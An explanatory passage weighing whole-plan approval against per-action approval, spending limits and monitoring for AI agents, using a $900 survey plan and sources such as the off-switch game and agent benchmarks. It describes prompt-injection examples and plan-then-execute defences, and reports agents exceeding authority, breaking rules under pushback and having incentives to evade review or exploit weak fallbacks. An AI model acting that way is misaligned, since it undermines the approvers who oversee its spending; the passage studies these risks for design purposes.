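For the survey, a closed window should leave the plan pending and perhaps trigger a reminder. If the software counted it as a final refusal, it could discard a plan the approver never read. Counting it as approval would be much worse, since the company could lose $900.

Microsoft's sample code comes close to that mistake. It asks the user to press Enter to approve the plan or to type feedback, so an empty reply counts as approval. In the .NET sample, a closed input stream also counts as approval, because the code turns a missing reply into an empty one. Developers can easily change this code, but they often copy samples. In ABI-Core's sample, if the request has no session in which to store a pending plan, the agent runs the plan without asking.

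Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, updated on 24 August 2026, has the fullest treatment of time limits. Its workflows can wait months or years for a decision. In its expense claim example, the wait ends after seven days. Another example sends a reminder after four hours and passes the request to a more senior person after 24. Cloudflare advises developers to escalate or reject requests automatically when time runs out. Both options still require human consent before a plan goes ahead, whereas automatic approval would not.

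Even here, the sample code leaves room for a serious error. The timeout example treats a missing approval as a timeout and stops the workflow, but the basic example has no such check. If the waiting function returns nothing at the deadline, the basic example would process an expense that nobody had approved. According to *Workflow steps and waits*, a tutorial on the same platform, the lower-level function for waiting raises an error at the deadline (24 hours by default). If that error reaches the workflow, the workflow would stop. A developer should test which of these happens before connecting the code to a payment.

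Cloudflare's sample audit table accepts only "approved" or "rejected" as a decision. If the developer records a timeout as "rejected", someone who checks the log later can't tell whether the approver turned down the plan or never responded. A third value for timeouts would fix that.

### Six systems compared

The table reflects the documentation as of early October 2026. Only Paperclip, Microsoft and ABI-Core have a review step for plans. The other three provide general approval or consent tools that a developer could use to build one.

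| System | Replies | Effect of a refusal | Effect of no answer | Not documented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip | Approve, reject, request revision | Discards the strategy, and the agent retries only if told to | The request stays pending | Any expiry; whether earlier versions survive a revision |
| Microsoft | Approve, revise | No outright refusal; feedback leads to a new plan | The workflow waits, but an empty reply approves in the samples | How to end the matter; any time limit; whether revisions count towards the limit on resets |
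| Cloudflare | Approve, reject | Raises an error in the workflow, with an optional reason | The developer chooses what follows the time limit | Any rule on resubmission |
| ABI-Core | Approve, reject, request changes | Cancels the plan | The plan stays in the session | How long the session lasts; any limit on revisions |
| Model Context Protocol | Accept, decline, cancel | The server decides, perhaps by offering alternatives | A closed dialog counts as "cancel" | Any time limit; how often a server may ask again |
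| OpenAI | Approve or reject, for one call or the rest of the run | Skips the call, and the agent continues | The run stays paused, and the developer can save it | Any time limit; any bar that outlasts the run |

None of the six has a documented rule for the money a refused plan would have used, apparently because none reserves money for a whole plan. Paperclip comes closest, with monthly budgets for its agents and a separate page where the human resolves a budget stop.

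After denying the survey plan, the approver still has to decide whether the manager may propose another use for the $1,000. If so, the manager can submit a new plan for the same money. If not, the human withdraws the grant and the goal ends. The software should prompt the approver to choose, because a denial alone could mean either.

Denying an amendment leaves the original plan in force and its money reserved, unless the approver also cancels the rest of the work. Suppose the manager asks for more money when A is finished and B has paid 100 respondents. At that point, the company has spent $352 and reserved $540. If the approver only denies the request, the $540 stays reserved.

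### How the fallback shapes the proposal

What happens after a denial also affects what a manager can get approved. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) showed this for local referendums on public spending. In its model, an official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget, and voters can only say yes or no. If they say no, a fallback applies, such as zero spending or last year's budget. Nobody else can propose an alternative, so voters compare the proposal only with the fallback, and the worse the fallback is for them, the larger the budget the official can get approved.

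The same logic works with a single approver. Suppose the approver wants the company to spend $500, and dislikes each dollar above or below that equally. They will accept any plan that misses $500 by no more than the fallback does. If a denial means that the company spends $0, the fallback misses by $500, so they accept up to $1,000. If a denial means that a $300 plan goes ahead, the fallback misses by only $200, so they accept no more than $700. For any fallback F below $500:

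highest acceptable plan = 500 + (500 − F) = 1,000 − F

Each dollar added to the fallback takes a dollar off what the manager can get. (At exactly the limit the approver is indifferent, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes.)

The survey plan costs $900, but this approver would prefer to spend $500. They will still approve the plan if the alternative is no survey, because $900 is closer to $500 than $0 is. But they will deny it if the alternative is the $300 survey of the company's own mailing list, which is closer still.

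In the model, the manager is in a stronger position when a rejected plan leaves it nothing to spend than when it leaves a modest budget, even though "no spending without approval" sounds like the strictest possible rule. Romer and Rosenthal similarly find that most voters may be better off when an official can levy some tax without a vote. They also expected trouble from "zero-base" budgeting, under which US federal programmes would regularly have to justify their spending from zero. Overworked committees might review the requests carelessly, and few would let an important programme end, so the agencies could gain power. An approver with 30 plans waiting and a deadline on each is in much the same position as those committees.

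A company can improve the fallback without giving up consent. The human first approves the small $300 plan, to run only if they deny the $900 one. They should still be able to choose neither. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the law sets the fallback, so the official can't control it. But a manager that wrote both plans could make the $300 plan so poor that the $900 one looked good next to it.

### Whether the model fits an AI manager

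Romer and Rosenthal assume that there is a single take-it-or-leave-it vote, and that the official knows what the voters want and seeks the largest budget that will pass. Some of these assumptions fit an AI manager better than others.

The take-it-or-leave-it assumption fits badly when the approver can ask for a $500 plan instead, as in any product that allows revision requests. It fits better when time is short. If the report is due tomorrow, there may be no time for another round, and a denial would then mean no survey. A manager that submits its plan late weakens the approver's position, even if the delay was unintentional.

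The manager also doesn't know at first that the approver wants to spend $500, and the $1,000 spending limit might mislead it. It could learn more from past approvals and from notes attached to denials. If a note gives the highest acceptable price, the manager can propose that price next time, which is another reason for approvers to be careful about how they explain a denial.

A language model has no obvious use for money, but one trained to produce thorough work could still lean towards large plans. Romer and Rosenthal's argument does not depend on greed either. They point out that a superintendent may sincerely believe that schools deserve more. In Ramp Labs' tests, coding agents usually chose to extend their own budgets, but this is weak evidence that a model would propose large plans, because those agents were extending work already under way.

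Romer and Rosenthal also consider an official with a preferred level of spending. Suppose the manager aims for $600. It proposes $600 whether the fallback is $0 or $300, because the approver would accept it either way. Only a fallback above $400 changes the proposal, because it lowers the approver's limit below $600. So a better fallback matters most with managers that aim for far more than the approver wants.

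The example assumes the approver dislikes overspending and underspending equally, but the model doesn't require this. If the approver dislikes overspending twice as much as underspending, the most they will accept when the fallback is $0 drops from $1,000 to $750.

The 1978 paper is theoretical, but Romer and Rosenthal proposed a test in Oregon, where a school district's fallback budget depended on its 1916 spending, raised by 6% a year. If the theory is right, districts that spent less in 1916 should have larger budgets now, other things being equal. A company that handles many plans could run a similar test on its AI manager by varying the stated fallback and comparing the budgets the manager proposes.

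Repeated proposals need a different model. In *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, Romer and Rosenthal (1979) also considered an official who exploits a sequence of elections. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) modelled a proposer who can keep making proposals, each tailored to what earlier votes have put in place. Under fairly broad conditions, the proposer gets their favourite outcome whatever the first fallback was. If this applied to plan approval, improving the fallback would achieve nothing.

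But their result concerns a legislature with several voters, where one majority can pass the first step and a different majority the next. A single approver with stable preferences accepts a change only if they like it at least as much as what they already have, so no series of accepted plans can leave them worse off, by their own standards, than the first fallback. The result is more worrying when several people share the approval queue, since each might accept a step that the others would have refused.

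## The case for approving the whole plan first

Rejecting a plan costs the company least while the manager has spent nothing beyond its planning allowance. This is the simplest reason to have the human decide before work begins, and some makers of agents give it in their advice. GitLab's playbook for software teams says the most effective checkpoint is a review of the plan before the agent writes any code. Finished code contains the plan's decisions about approach, scope and assumptions, so a reviewer at that stage can catch mistakes in the code but will struggle to overturn the plan behind it.

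Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) makes a similar case for Plan Mode, which adds plan approval to the coding agent Claude Code and still lets the user step in later. Anthropic says this moves oversight from single steps to the overall strategy, where users most want to exercise judgment, but it sells the product and gives no figures for that claim. According to xAI's *Plan mode*, the company's coding tool presents the plan for review even when the user has set the agent to approve its other actions automatically.

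In the customer survey, if B's worker asked permission for each $3 payment, every request would look reasonable. The approver could say yes 200 times without considering whether 200 answers are worth $600. The plan shows that B takes two thirds of the $900 and that C and D are useless without it. It also shows what is missing, such as a subtask for checking the analysis, which no request to approve a single action can show.

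### Correcting the plan before work starts

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which the user and the agent edit the plan together. In one example, a user asks the agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop, and the agent plans to look on Amazon. The user knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells the charger. The request was clear, but the user had no reason to mention the shop until they saw the plan. Mozannar and colleagues hypothesize that early corrections take much less effort than later ones.

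Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured something close to it in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They removed a piece of information from each of 84 tasks and gave it to the agent at a set point in the run. The missing piece was sometimes the goal (what the agent should produce) and sometimes an input (which data to use). The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

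| Tasks and missing information | Known from the start | At 10% of the run | At 30% | At 50% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tool-use tasks, goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Short tool-use tasks, input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Code repair, goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Simulated office work, goal | 20% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 12% | 12% |

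The first row is the best evidence for early review. An agent that learned the goal a tenth of the way through did almost as well as one that knew it from the start, but an agent that learned it 30% of the way through lost most of the benefit. That row is based on only 18 pairs of task and model, and the other rows are less clear. In the office work, the agents failed most tasks whatever they knew. In code repair, late information still helped a good deal, which conflicts with the claim in the paper's summary that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none.

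Wasted work rose with delay on all three sets of tasks. In the office work, it rose from nothing at 10% of the run to about 22% of the agent's earlier actions at 90%. For the survey, suppose the person who set the goal meant former customers, but the manager assumed current ones. Once A is finished and B has paid 100 respondents, correcting this wastes most of the $352 already spent.

Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may do better, but the result supports a fixed early checkpoint over relying on the agent to ask. No human read a plan in any of these runs. The researchers supplied the missing fact automatically, whereas an approver would first have to notice that something was wrong.

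### One decision in place of many

By default, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a budget that each request uses up. A reviewer who gets five requests reads each one carefully, but by the three-hundredth routine request is likely to approve a harmful one. On this view, asking about more actions can make a system less safe.

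*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* finds that approval of each action is "already showing strain" and lists reviewing plans before execution as one way to go beyond it.

This argument is stronger against approving each action than for approving the plan, since standing limits would also reduce the number of requests. Having fewer decisions also makes each one matter more. A careless click on the plan can lose $900, compared with $3 for a careless click on a $3 payment.

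### Fixing the plan before the agent reads outside material

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in outside material that an agent reads. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes several defences. In one of them, "plan-then-execute", the agent fixes a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted material, so nothing it reads later can add a call to the list.

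In their example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The assistant plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss at a fixed address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry cannot make the assistant write to a different address or delete a file, but it can still change what the email says. Similarly, if a respondent typed "pay me another $500" into the survey's comment box, C could not obey because it would have no payment call. The comment could still distort C's analysis, and then the report.

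The pattern's protection comes from the order of events, so it works with or without human approval. Approval adds a check for malicious instructions in the user's own request, which the pattern does not cover. For example, an employee might paste a paragraph from a website into the goal without noticing a malicious instruction in it. If the plan then listed a strange recipient, the approver would have a chance to catch it.

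The survey plan doesn't quite meet the conditions under which a staged plan gets the full benefit. The pattern fixes exact tool calls, but "recruit and pay 200 respondents" leaves the worker to choose them, unless the gate also restricts B's tools and recipients. The manager may also have used its planning allowance to look up what survey panels charge, in which case it read outside material before the plan was fixed. *PlanGuard* (2026) avoids this with a separate planner that sees only the user's instruction and the definitions of the available tools, so it could not look up a price.

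Making a plan more secure can also make it harder to read. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a stricter version in which the agent writes its plan as a computer program. Approvers who can't read the program can't review it well. Mozannar and colleagues chose plain sentences for their prototype because a program, though more flexible, is harder for users to understand.

### Separating the proposal from the approval

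Economists made a version of the argument for separate approval long before AI agents existed. In *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), Fama and Jensen asked why large companies, charities and mutual funds survive even though the people who run them don't bear most of the gains or losses. The people who do bear them are called "residual claimants", usually shareholders, and they get whatever is left after the organisation has paid everyone it promised to pay. Fama and Jensen divided a decision into four steps, which fit the survey quite well.

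| Step | What it involves | In the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Proposing how to use resources | The manager drafts the plan |
| Ratification | Choosing which proposals go ahead | The approver decides |
| Implementation | Carrying out the decision | The workers do A to D |
| Monitoring | Measuring performance and giving rewards | Someone checks the spending and the results |

Fama and Jensen call initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control". They hypothesise that when managers don't bear the losses, organisations that survive assign management and control to different people. Someone who wants to spend other people's money on a bad project then needs a second person's approval. A board of directors provides this check at the top of a company, and auditors apply the same principle lower down when they advise that whoever bills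 customers should not also record their payments.

Separating proposal from approval is not always worthwhile. Fama and Jensen think that when one or two people in a small firm have all the relevant knowledge, it is efficient for them to propose and approve their own decisions. The firm controls the risk by making these people its owners, so that they lose their own money when they choose badly. This wouldn't work for an AI manager, which owns nothing and loses nothing if the company wastes $600 on respondents. An AI manager is more like the manager of a small nonprofit, who doesn't bear the losses either. Fama and Jensen expect small nonprofits to separate the two roles even when it would otherwise be more efficient to leave both to one person.

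Fama and Jensen's theory only partly supports plan approval. Decision control consists of ratification and monitoring, and an approver who never checks the work after approving the plan does only the first. Fama and Jensen were also writing about people who care about their pay and reputation, and it is not obvious what reward would discipline a language model.

### A manager that chooses to wait

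Fama and Jensen explain why the company would want the manager to wait, and *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have an incentive to do so. In the game, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure how much a possible action is worth to them. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. For an AI manager, switching off corresponds to dropping the plan.

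Suppose the survey would be worth $1,200 to the company if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. After the $900 cost, the plan is worth either +$300 or −$900, and the manager puts the chance of success at 0.9. Its three choices are worth, on average:

- act at once: 0.9 × 300 − 0.1 × 900 = $180
- drop the plan: $0
- wait for an approver who knows which case it is: 0.9 × 300 + 0.1 × 0 = $270

Approval is therefore worth $270 − $180 = $90, which is the average loss that it prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula. If U is the value of the plan, the gain from waiting is the smaller of two amounts:

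gain = min( average of U when U > 0 × chance that U > 0, average of −U when U < 0 × chance that U < 0 )

In this example, approval is worth min(270, 90) = $90. It saves $90 on average if the manager would otherwise have acted, and recovers $270 on average if the manager would otherwise have dropped the plan. If the chance of failure were 40%, acting at once would lose $180 on average, so the manager would drop the plan. Approval would then also be worth $180, the average gain it would recover. Approval is worth most, $225, when the chance of failure is 25%, because acting and dropping the plan are then equally good.

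Their theorem shows that, with a rational approver, the gain is never negative and is positive whenever the manager thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. This is a demanding sense of "rational", because the approver has to know whether the plan is good and always decide accordingly. The theorem also assumes that the manager has the same goals as the human and that asking uses no time or other resources.

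The argument fails when the manager is certain of its plan. If it is sure that the survey is worth $300, a perfect approver adds nothing, and the manager has no reason to prefer waiting. If it also expects the approver to turn down good plans one time in 20, waiting is worth only $285, so it would rather not ask. Overconfident managers therefore have the most reason to avoid review. Making a manager very unsure doesn't solve the problem, because it then asks too often to be useful, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also notes.

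The result also fails if review costs more than it saves, which in this example means more than $90. Approvers who make mistakes weaken the case too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which one the code suits. Each combination is equally likely.

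| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which gives an average of 1. If the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average rises to 1.75. Always waiting is therefore not the best policy, even with a perfectly rational human. The problem disappears if the assistant can tell the human everything it knows, so a manager should include in its plan the facts behind its choices, such as the other panels it considered and what they charged.

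If something outside the manager enforces the approval requirement, the manager has to wait whether or not it sees a reason to. The company gets the same $90 on average, provided the approver is as good as the model assumes. The manager's incentives still affect whether it looks for a way around the requirement.

### What the case depends on

Supporters of early review make exceptions. GitLab advises lighter checks for small changes that are easy to undo, partly because teams avoid reviews that become a burden. xAI would skip the plan for an obvious bug fix and for pure research, where the agent should explore instead.

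Research is the harder exception. *Kaer* (2026) points out that a plan fixed before execution has to allow for every course the work might take. Its proposed system for revising plans securely starts with a minimal plan and changes it when a subtask fails. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) notes that designs with a fixed plan have so far worked in simple settings, where the agent knows all its tools and their effects beforehand. In tests on ordinary computer tasks, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) let the planner write branches for different situations, and found that the quality of the plan largely determined how useful the agent was.

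The case also depends on the approver being able to tell a good plan from a bad one, which experiments on human reviewers can test. Someone in marketing could probably judge whether $3 is a fair price for an answer, but may have no idea whether 200 answers are enough for the analysis in C. If so, their approval of that line is weak evidence that 200 is enough.

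## The case for approving actions singly, or for limits and monitoring

Whoever approves the survey plan agrees to spend $600 on respondents before anyone has seen the survey panel's terms. The panel may refuse refunds, add a service fee or renew the order next month unless someone cancels. Supporters of action approval think a human should consent to a payment only when they can see the payee, the amount and the terms, which is often just before payment.

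PYMNTS, a payments news site, gives the example of a shopper who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. The agent can then pick the flights, buy non-refundable tickets, pay for insurance and spread the cost over several charges without asking again or exceeding the budget. If something goes wrong, there is often no record of which choices the shopper approved. One proposed remedy, the Legal Context Protocol, records the merchant's terms and what the agent accepted, and stops expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them.

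Tsipursky, in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, imagines an employee who approves an order for machinery after checking the supplier, quantity and maximum price. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet, orders more and changes the shipping address. Tsipursky would have the software cancel an approval if any such term changes materially, and suggests that permission for a narrowly defined action might last five minutes. The gate for a staged plan already works similarly, since any edit changes the digest. But a payment request can include final terms that were not available when the manager wrote the plan.

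### Two kinds of consent in the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for purchases by AI agents. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since transferred it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in and proving identity. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the latest version as of early October 2026, distinguishes consent to an exact purchase from consent to an intention with set limits.

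In "Human Present" mode, the agent fills a cart, the merchant signs the final checkout, and the user approves it. This approval produces two signed documents, called mandates. The merchant gets one that covers the goods, and the payment companies get one that covers the payment. Both contain a digest of the merchant's checkout, so the agent can't use them for a different order. These mandates are "closed" because no details remain to be settled.

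In "Human Not Present" mode, the user approves a set of constraints and leaves. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the examples of buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100 and buying two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. Before the user leaves, the agent has to repeat back what it thinks the user wants, and the user confirms it, for instance with a fingerprint. This produces an "open" mandate that only that agent can use. The mandate should expire as soon as the task allows, and the sample in the documentation lasts one hour. When the agent finds a suitable order, the agent itself signs a "closed" mandate for it, and the merchant and payment companies check the order against the user's constraints.

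In both modes, the user's consent screen and all the checks must run on ordinary code without a language model. The FIDO Alliance says the second mode, new in version 0.2, is meant for purchases where speed or timing is critical. For example, concert tickets may sell out before the user wakes up to approve the purchase.

Approving a staged plan is closer to signing an open mandate than a closed one. For subtask B, an open payment mandate could name the survey panel as the only payee and allow at most four payments of up to $150 each, $600 in total. This mandate would add a few conditions to line B of the plan, and both the payment companies and the company's own gate would check them. A supporter of action approval could accept the whole plan and still want a human to approve the closed mandate for each of the four payments.

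AP2 also has a middle course. A merchant that isn't sure an order matches what the user wanted can return an error that brings the user back to approve the exact checkout. Staged delegation could likewise require further approval only when a detail the plan left open turns out to matter. But AP2 relies on either the merchant or the company that supplies the card details to raise the problem. The merchant wants the sale, so the other company may have less reason to stay quiet.

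Version 0.2 does not cover passing mandates from one agent to another, so in the survey the manager could not use it to give B's worker the right to spend. A total budget also requires someone to add up earlier payments, which is hard when they go to different merchants. EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications for chip cards, has drafted a framework for this problem and took comments on it until 30 September 2026. It proposes a shared record of what the consumer authorized, which merchants and banks could look up before, during and after a purchase. So the industry has worked out consent to one exact order in more detail than consent to a budget spent over time.

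### Asking only about risky actions

Few supporters of action approval want a human to approve each of 200 payments of $3. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends that companies sort actions by risk. By default, an agent may read data without approval but needs one reviewer to approve low-risk changes. Financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, such as several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel. Software assigns each action to a tier based on its type and on details of the request, such as its timing, its source and the number of similar earlier requests.

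AWS wants ordinary code to make this decision. A language model may contribute an assessment, but the code has to check it, because text the model reads could lead it to classify a risky request as harmless. The reviewer should see the proposed action along with the agent's reasoning, its data and the likely consequences. If nobody answers in time, AWS, like Cloudflare, would have the system pass the request to someone else or block the action.

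In the survey, the agent could read customer records for C without asking, but B's payments would all fall into the strictest tier, so the reviewer would again face 200 requests. To avoid this, AWS proposes a "persistent trust grant", where a reviewer approves a narrow pattern once and later actions that match it go ahead. A grant might cover $3 payments to respondents whose answers the panel has confirmed, but AWS rules out a grant for all payments. For riskier actions, AWS would either forbid such grants or make the reviewer renew them at set intervals. If the reviewer renewed the $3 grant after every 50 respondents, B would need four decisions, each covering $150.

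AWS acknowledges that these grants move human judgment from when the agent acts to when the reviewer makes the grant. A trust grant is therefore a small plan approval, except that the reviewer doesn't see the other subtasks and can't tell from the request whether C needs 200 answers. The guidance includes no test results, so it is better evidence of how a large supplier thinks about the problem than of how well the tiers work.

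### Whether an agent knows when to ask

A company could also leave the tiers out and let the agent decide when to ask. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, tested how well ten models do this. The benchmark, from October 2026, has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model has four possible responses:

- go ahead with the action
- ask the user for permission
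- ask for a fact that is missing
- refuse

Many earlier tests merged an agent's requests for information, such as asking which of two files the user means, with its requests for permission, such as asking whether it may permanently delete a file. The two call for different remedies because an agent asking for permission already has all the facts.

The core of the benchmark is 48 matched pairs of scenarios, 12 for each of four features. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. The first version has the agent move a thumbnail image to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, and the second has it delete the image permanently. A model that takes reversibility into account should act less often in the second version.

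| Feature | What changes within a pair | Change in how often models acted |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The user asked for something narrower than the proposed action | Down 78.3 to 100 points |
| Reversibility | Nobody can undo the action | Down 16.7 to 63.3 points |
| Stakes | A mistake would cost more | Between no change and down 65 points |
| Visibility | Other people will see the result | Between down 16.7 and up 1.7 points |

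All ten models reacted strongly when the user had not asked for the action, which is reassuring. The figures for reversibility and stakes are rough, because 13 of those 24 pairs also changed something else. When Pochampally counted only the pairs without this problem, the effect of higher stakes on GPT-5.6 Sol shrank from 41.7 points to 12, while the effect on Claude Opus 4.8 grew to 100 points.

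Three computer science students with AI experience, who had not helped build the benchmark, labelled every scenario independently. They were unanimous on 79 scenarios, split two to one on 70 and reached no majority on seven. Their agreement on whether the agent should act at all was moderate (0.543 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Almost all the majority labels were "act" (69) or "ask for permission" (71); eight were to ask for a missing fact and one was to refuse. The "right answer" is therefore usually the one at least two of the three students chose, and Pochampally doesn't treat it as ground truth.

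The models agreed with the majority on 50.6% to 73.4% of scenarios. Pochampally compared each student with the other two in the same way and found agreement of 73.8% to 79.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 54.8% of the cases where the students would have held back, Claude Opus 4.8 in 40.3% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 20.2%.

Agreement with the students was a poor guide to judgment. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looked for certain words, such as risk words outside the instruction, to show that a policy can score high while missing what matters. The rule agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did, but its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, compared with 22 to 34 for the models.

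The result that should worry a company most is that every model asked the user less often when it did the tasks itself with simulated tools than when it judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which had the best agreement score, chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments but in only 4.2% of the runs with tools. The cause of the drop is unknown because the two set-ups differed in several ways, including that nobody mentioned permission in the second.

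Written rules worked much better. Three of the models scored between 97.3% and 100% when the right decision followed from an explicit policy, and their only errors were unnecessary questions. This is a reason for a company to write down when the agent must ask, whether it uses tiers or standing limits. A gate is still needed, because Sikaroudi's airline agents also had an explicit rule and broke it when customers pushed back.

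Pochampally also tested what the agent does when the answer to its question is a plain "yes". It took the action in 117 of 120 cases (97.5%) when it had asked a simple permission question, 75% when the question also asked for information, 65% when it had offered an alternative, and 33.3% when it had asked about timing. An approval screen with two buttons therefore suits only simple permission questions, and a question such as "Should I pay the panel now or wait for the discount?" needs a written answer.

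The scenarios are invented, and newer models may behave differently. But in AuthorizationBench, another recent benchmark Pochampally cites, agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so less often when they had asked the user first.

### Approving rules instead of actions

Supporters of standing limits start from how organisations already work. A company doesn't ask its finance director to approve each taxi fare. The director approves an expenses policy, and employees act within it. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, argue that AI agents need the same arrangement, and they define a "delegation envelope", the set of actions that an agent may take without asking:

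D = { a in A : σ(a) and ε(a) and π(a) and ι(a) }

A is the set of all actions open to the agent. An action a specifies the operation, its object and content, who carries it out, the tool used and the time. Drafting an email and sending it are therefore different actions, even when the text is the same. Each of the four Greek letters stands for a test the action must pass. The examples in the last column apply the tests to a $3 payment in subtask B.

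| Test | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| σ (meaning) | Is this what the human asked for? | The payment is for a completed answer to this survey |
| ε (evidence) | Does it rest on sources that the company accepts? | The panel's current records confirm the answer |
| π (procedure) | Does the agent use a permitted method? | The money comes from the survey account and leaves a receipt |
| ι (institution) | Does this agent have the authority? | The payment is no more than $5 |

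If an action passes all four tests, the agent may go ahead. If the action is close to a limit, the agent must ask first, and if it is beyond one, the agent must pass the matter to a human or do nothing. Armesto and Kolb give the example of an agent that rebooks a business trip after a meeting moves. It may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin class stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. Within those limits, it can put a fare on hold and draft a message to the traveller. It must ask about a fare increase close to $200, and it may not change an international trip without approval.

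Software can't always be certain that an action passes. For these cases, Armesto and Kolb compare the probability that all four tests hold with a threshold that rises with the severity of the action:

P( σ(a) and ε(a) and π(a) and ι(a) ) ≥ α( R(a) )

R(a) is the severity and α is the threshold. Suppose the software is 98% sure that each of four independent tests holds. The chance that all four hold is 0.98⁴, or about 92%. That would be enough for a $3 payment with a 90% threshold, but not for a $600 payment with a 99% threshold.

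The tests above apply to each action separately, so Armesto and Kolb add a condition on the whole sequence, which can cover total risk, the order of the steps and who performs each one. For example, a company may allow an employee to draft payments and to approve them, but not to do both for the same payment. The survey's $1,000 total is another such condition.

Standing limits don't show the human what the manager plans to do. Under a limit of $5 per payment and $1,000 in total, the manager could spend $900 on a survey of current customers when the company wanted to hear from former ones. A supporter of limits can reply that the human accepted this risk when they set the limit, and that the company can lose no more than $1,000. They can also argue that someone with 30 plans to read may read them all badly, whereas it is worth spending an afternoon on one rule that covers 30 jobs.

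The framework is conceptual, and Armesto and Kolb don't report tests of a working system. They stress that "authorized" means only that an action fits the company's policy, which may be bad. To measure how stable an envelope is, they propose rewording the rules without changing their meaning and checking whether the set of permitted actions changes. An envelope may score poorly on this measure if a language model judges the tests, since Pochampally found that rewording a question without changing its meaning changed how often one model acted by 52.5 points. A payment cap in ordinary code would not have this problem.

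### Monitoring with the power to interrupt

Limits set the most that a company can lose, and monitoring is supposed to keep the actual loss below that, because the human who watches can stop the work at any time. How much this saves depends on speed:

loss before the stop = spending per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to stop)

Suppose something goes wrong with B and the worker pays one respondent every ten seconds, or $18 a minute. If the human needs five minutes to notice and one to stop the worker, the company loses $108 instead of $600. If the worker pays one respondent every second, it spends the whole $600 in three minutes and 20 seconds, before the human has noticed.

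Even regulators have doubts about monitoring because of the speed and volume of agents' decisions. Erik P's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* responds to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators. He says the FSB's own report states that real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions becomes impractical at scale. In his reading, the report then relies on human oversight and on holding people to account afterwards, which leaves a gap when the agent acts.

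If the FSB is right, its point is a stronger objection to action approval than to monitoring. A monitor can check a sample, but an approver has to answer every request before the work can continue. The problem is smaller for plan approval, which needs one decision per job, though a company with thousands of jobs a day would still face it.

Erik P proposes that software check each action as it happens, as banks do with cash withdrawals. When someone withdraws $200 from another bank's machine on a Saturday, several institutions each verify their part before the cash comes out, and the banks use the record to settle up on Monday. For AI agents, the software would check who is acting, where the request came from, whether consent is still valid, whether the action is authorized, and who is liable. A human could withdraw consent at any time, and the agent's next action would fail the check. Nobody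 would have to watch the work to be able to interrupt it, but someone would still have to notice a reason to do so.

The safest way to stop also depends on the work. In his scheme, payments and irreversible actions don't go ahead if the check is unavailable. A robot should lose the power to make dangerous movements but keep its sensors running, because a sudden shutdown can cause harm. He notes that methods for undoing actions are well developed for financial transactions, rare for emails and nonexistent for physical movement. Even payments may be hard to undo in the survey, where the company would have to ask up to 200 strangers to return $3 each. He is arguing for his own proposal and reports no trials of it.

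### Review by another AI

If humans can't keep up with an agent's actions, another AI might be able to review them. Boredom won't affect its review of the two-hundredth payment, and the work can continue overnight.

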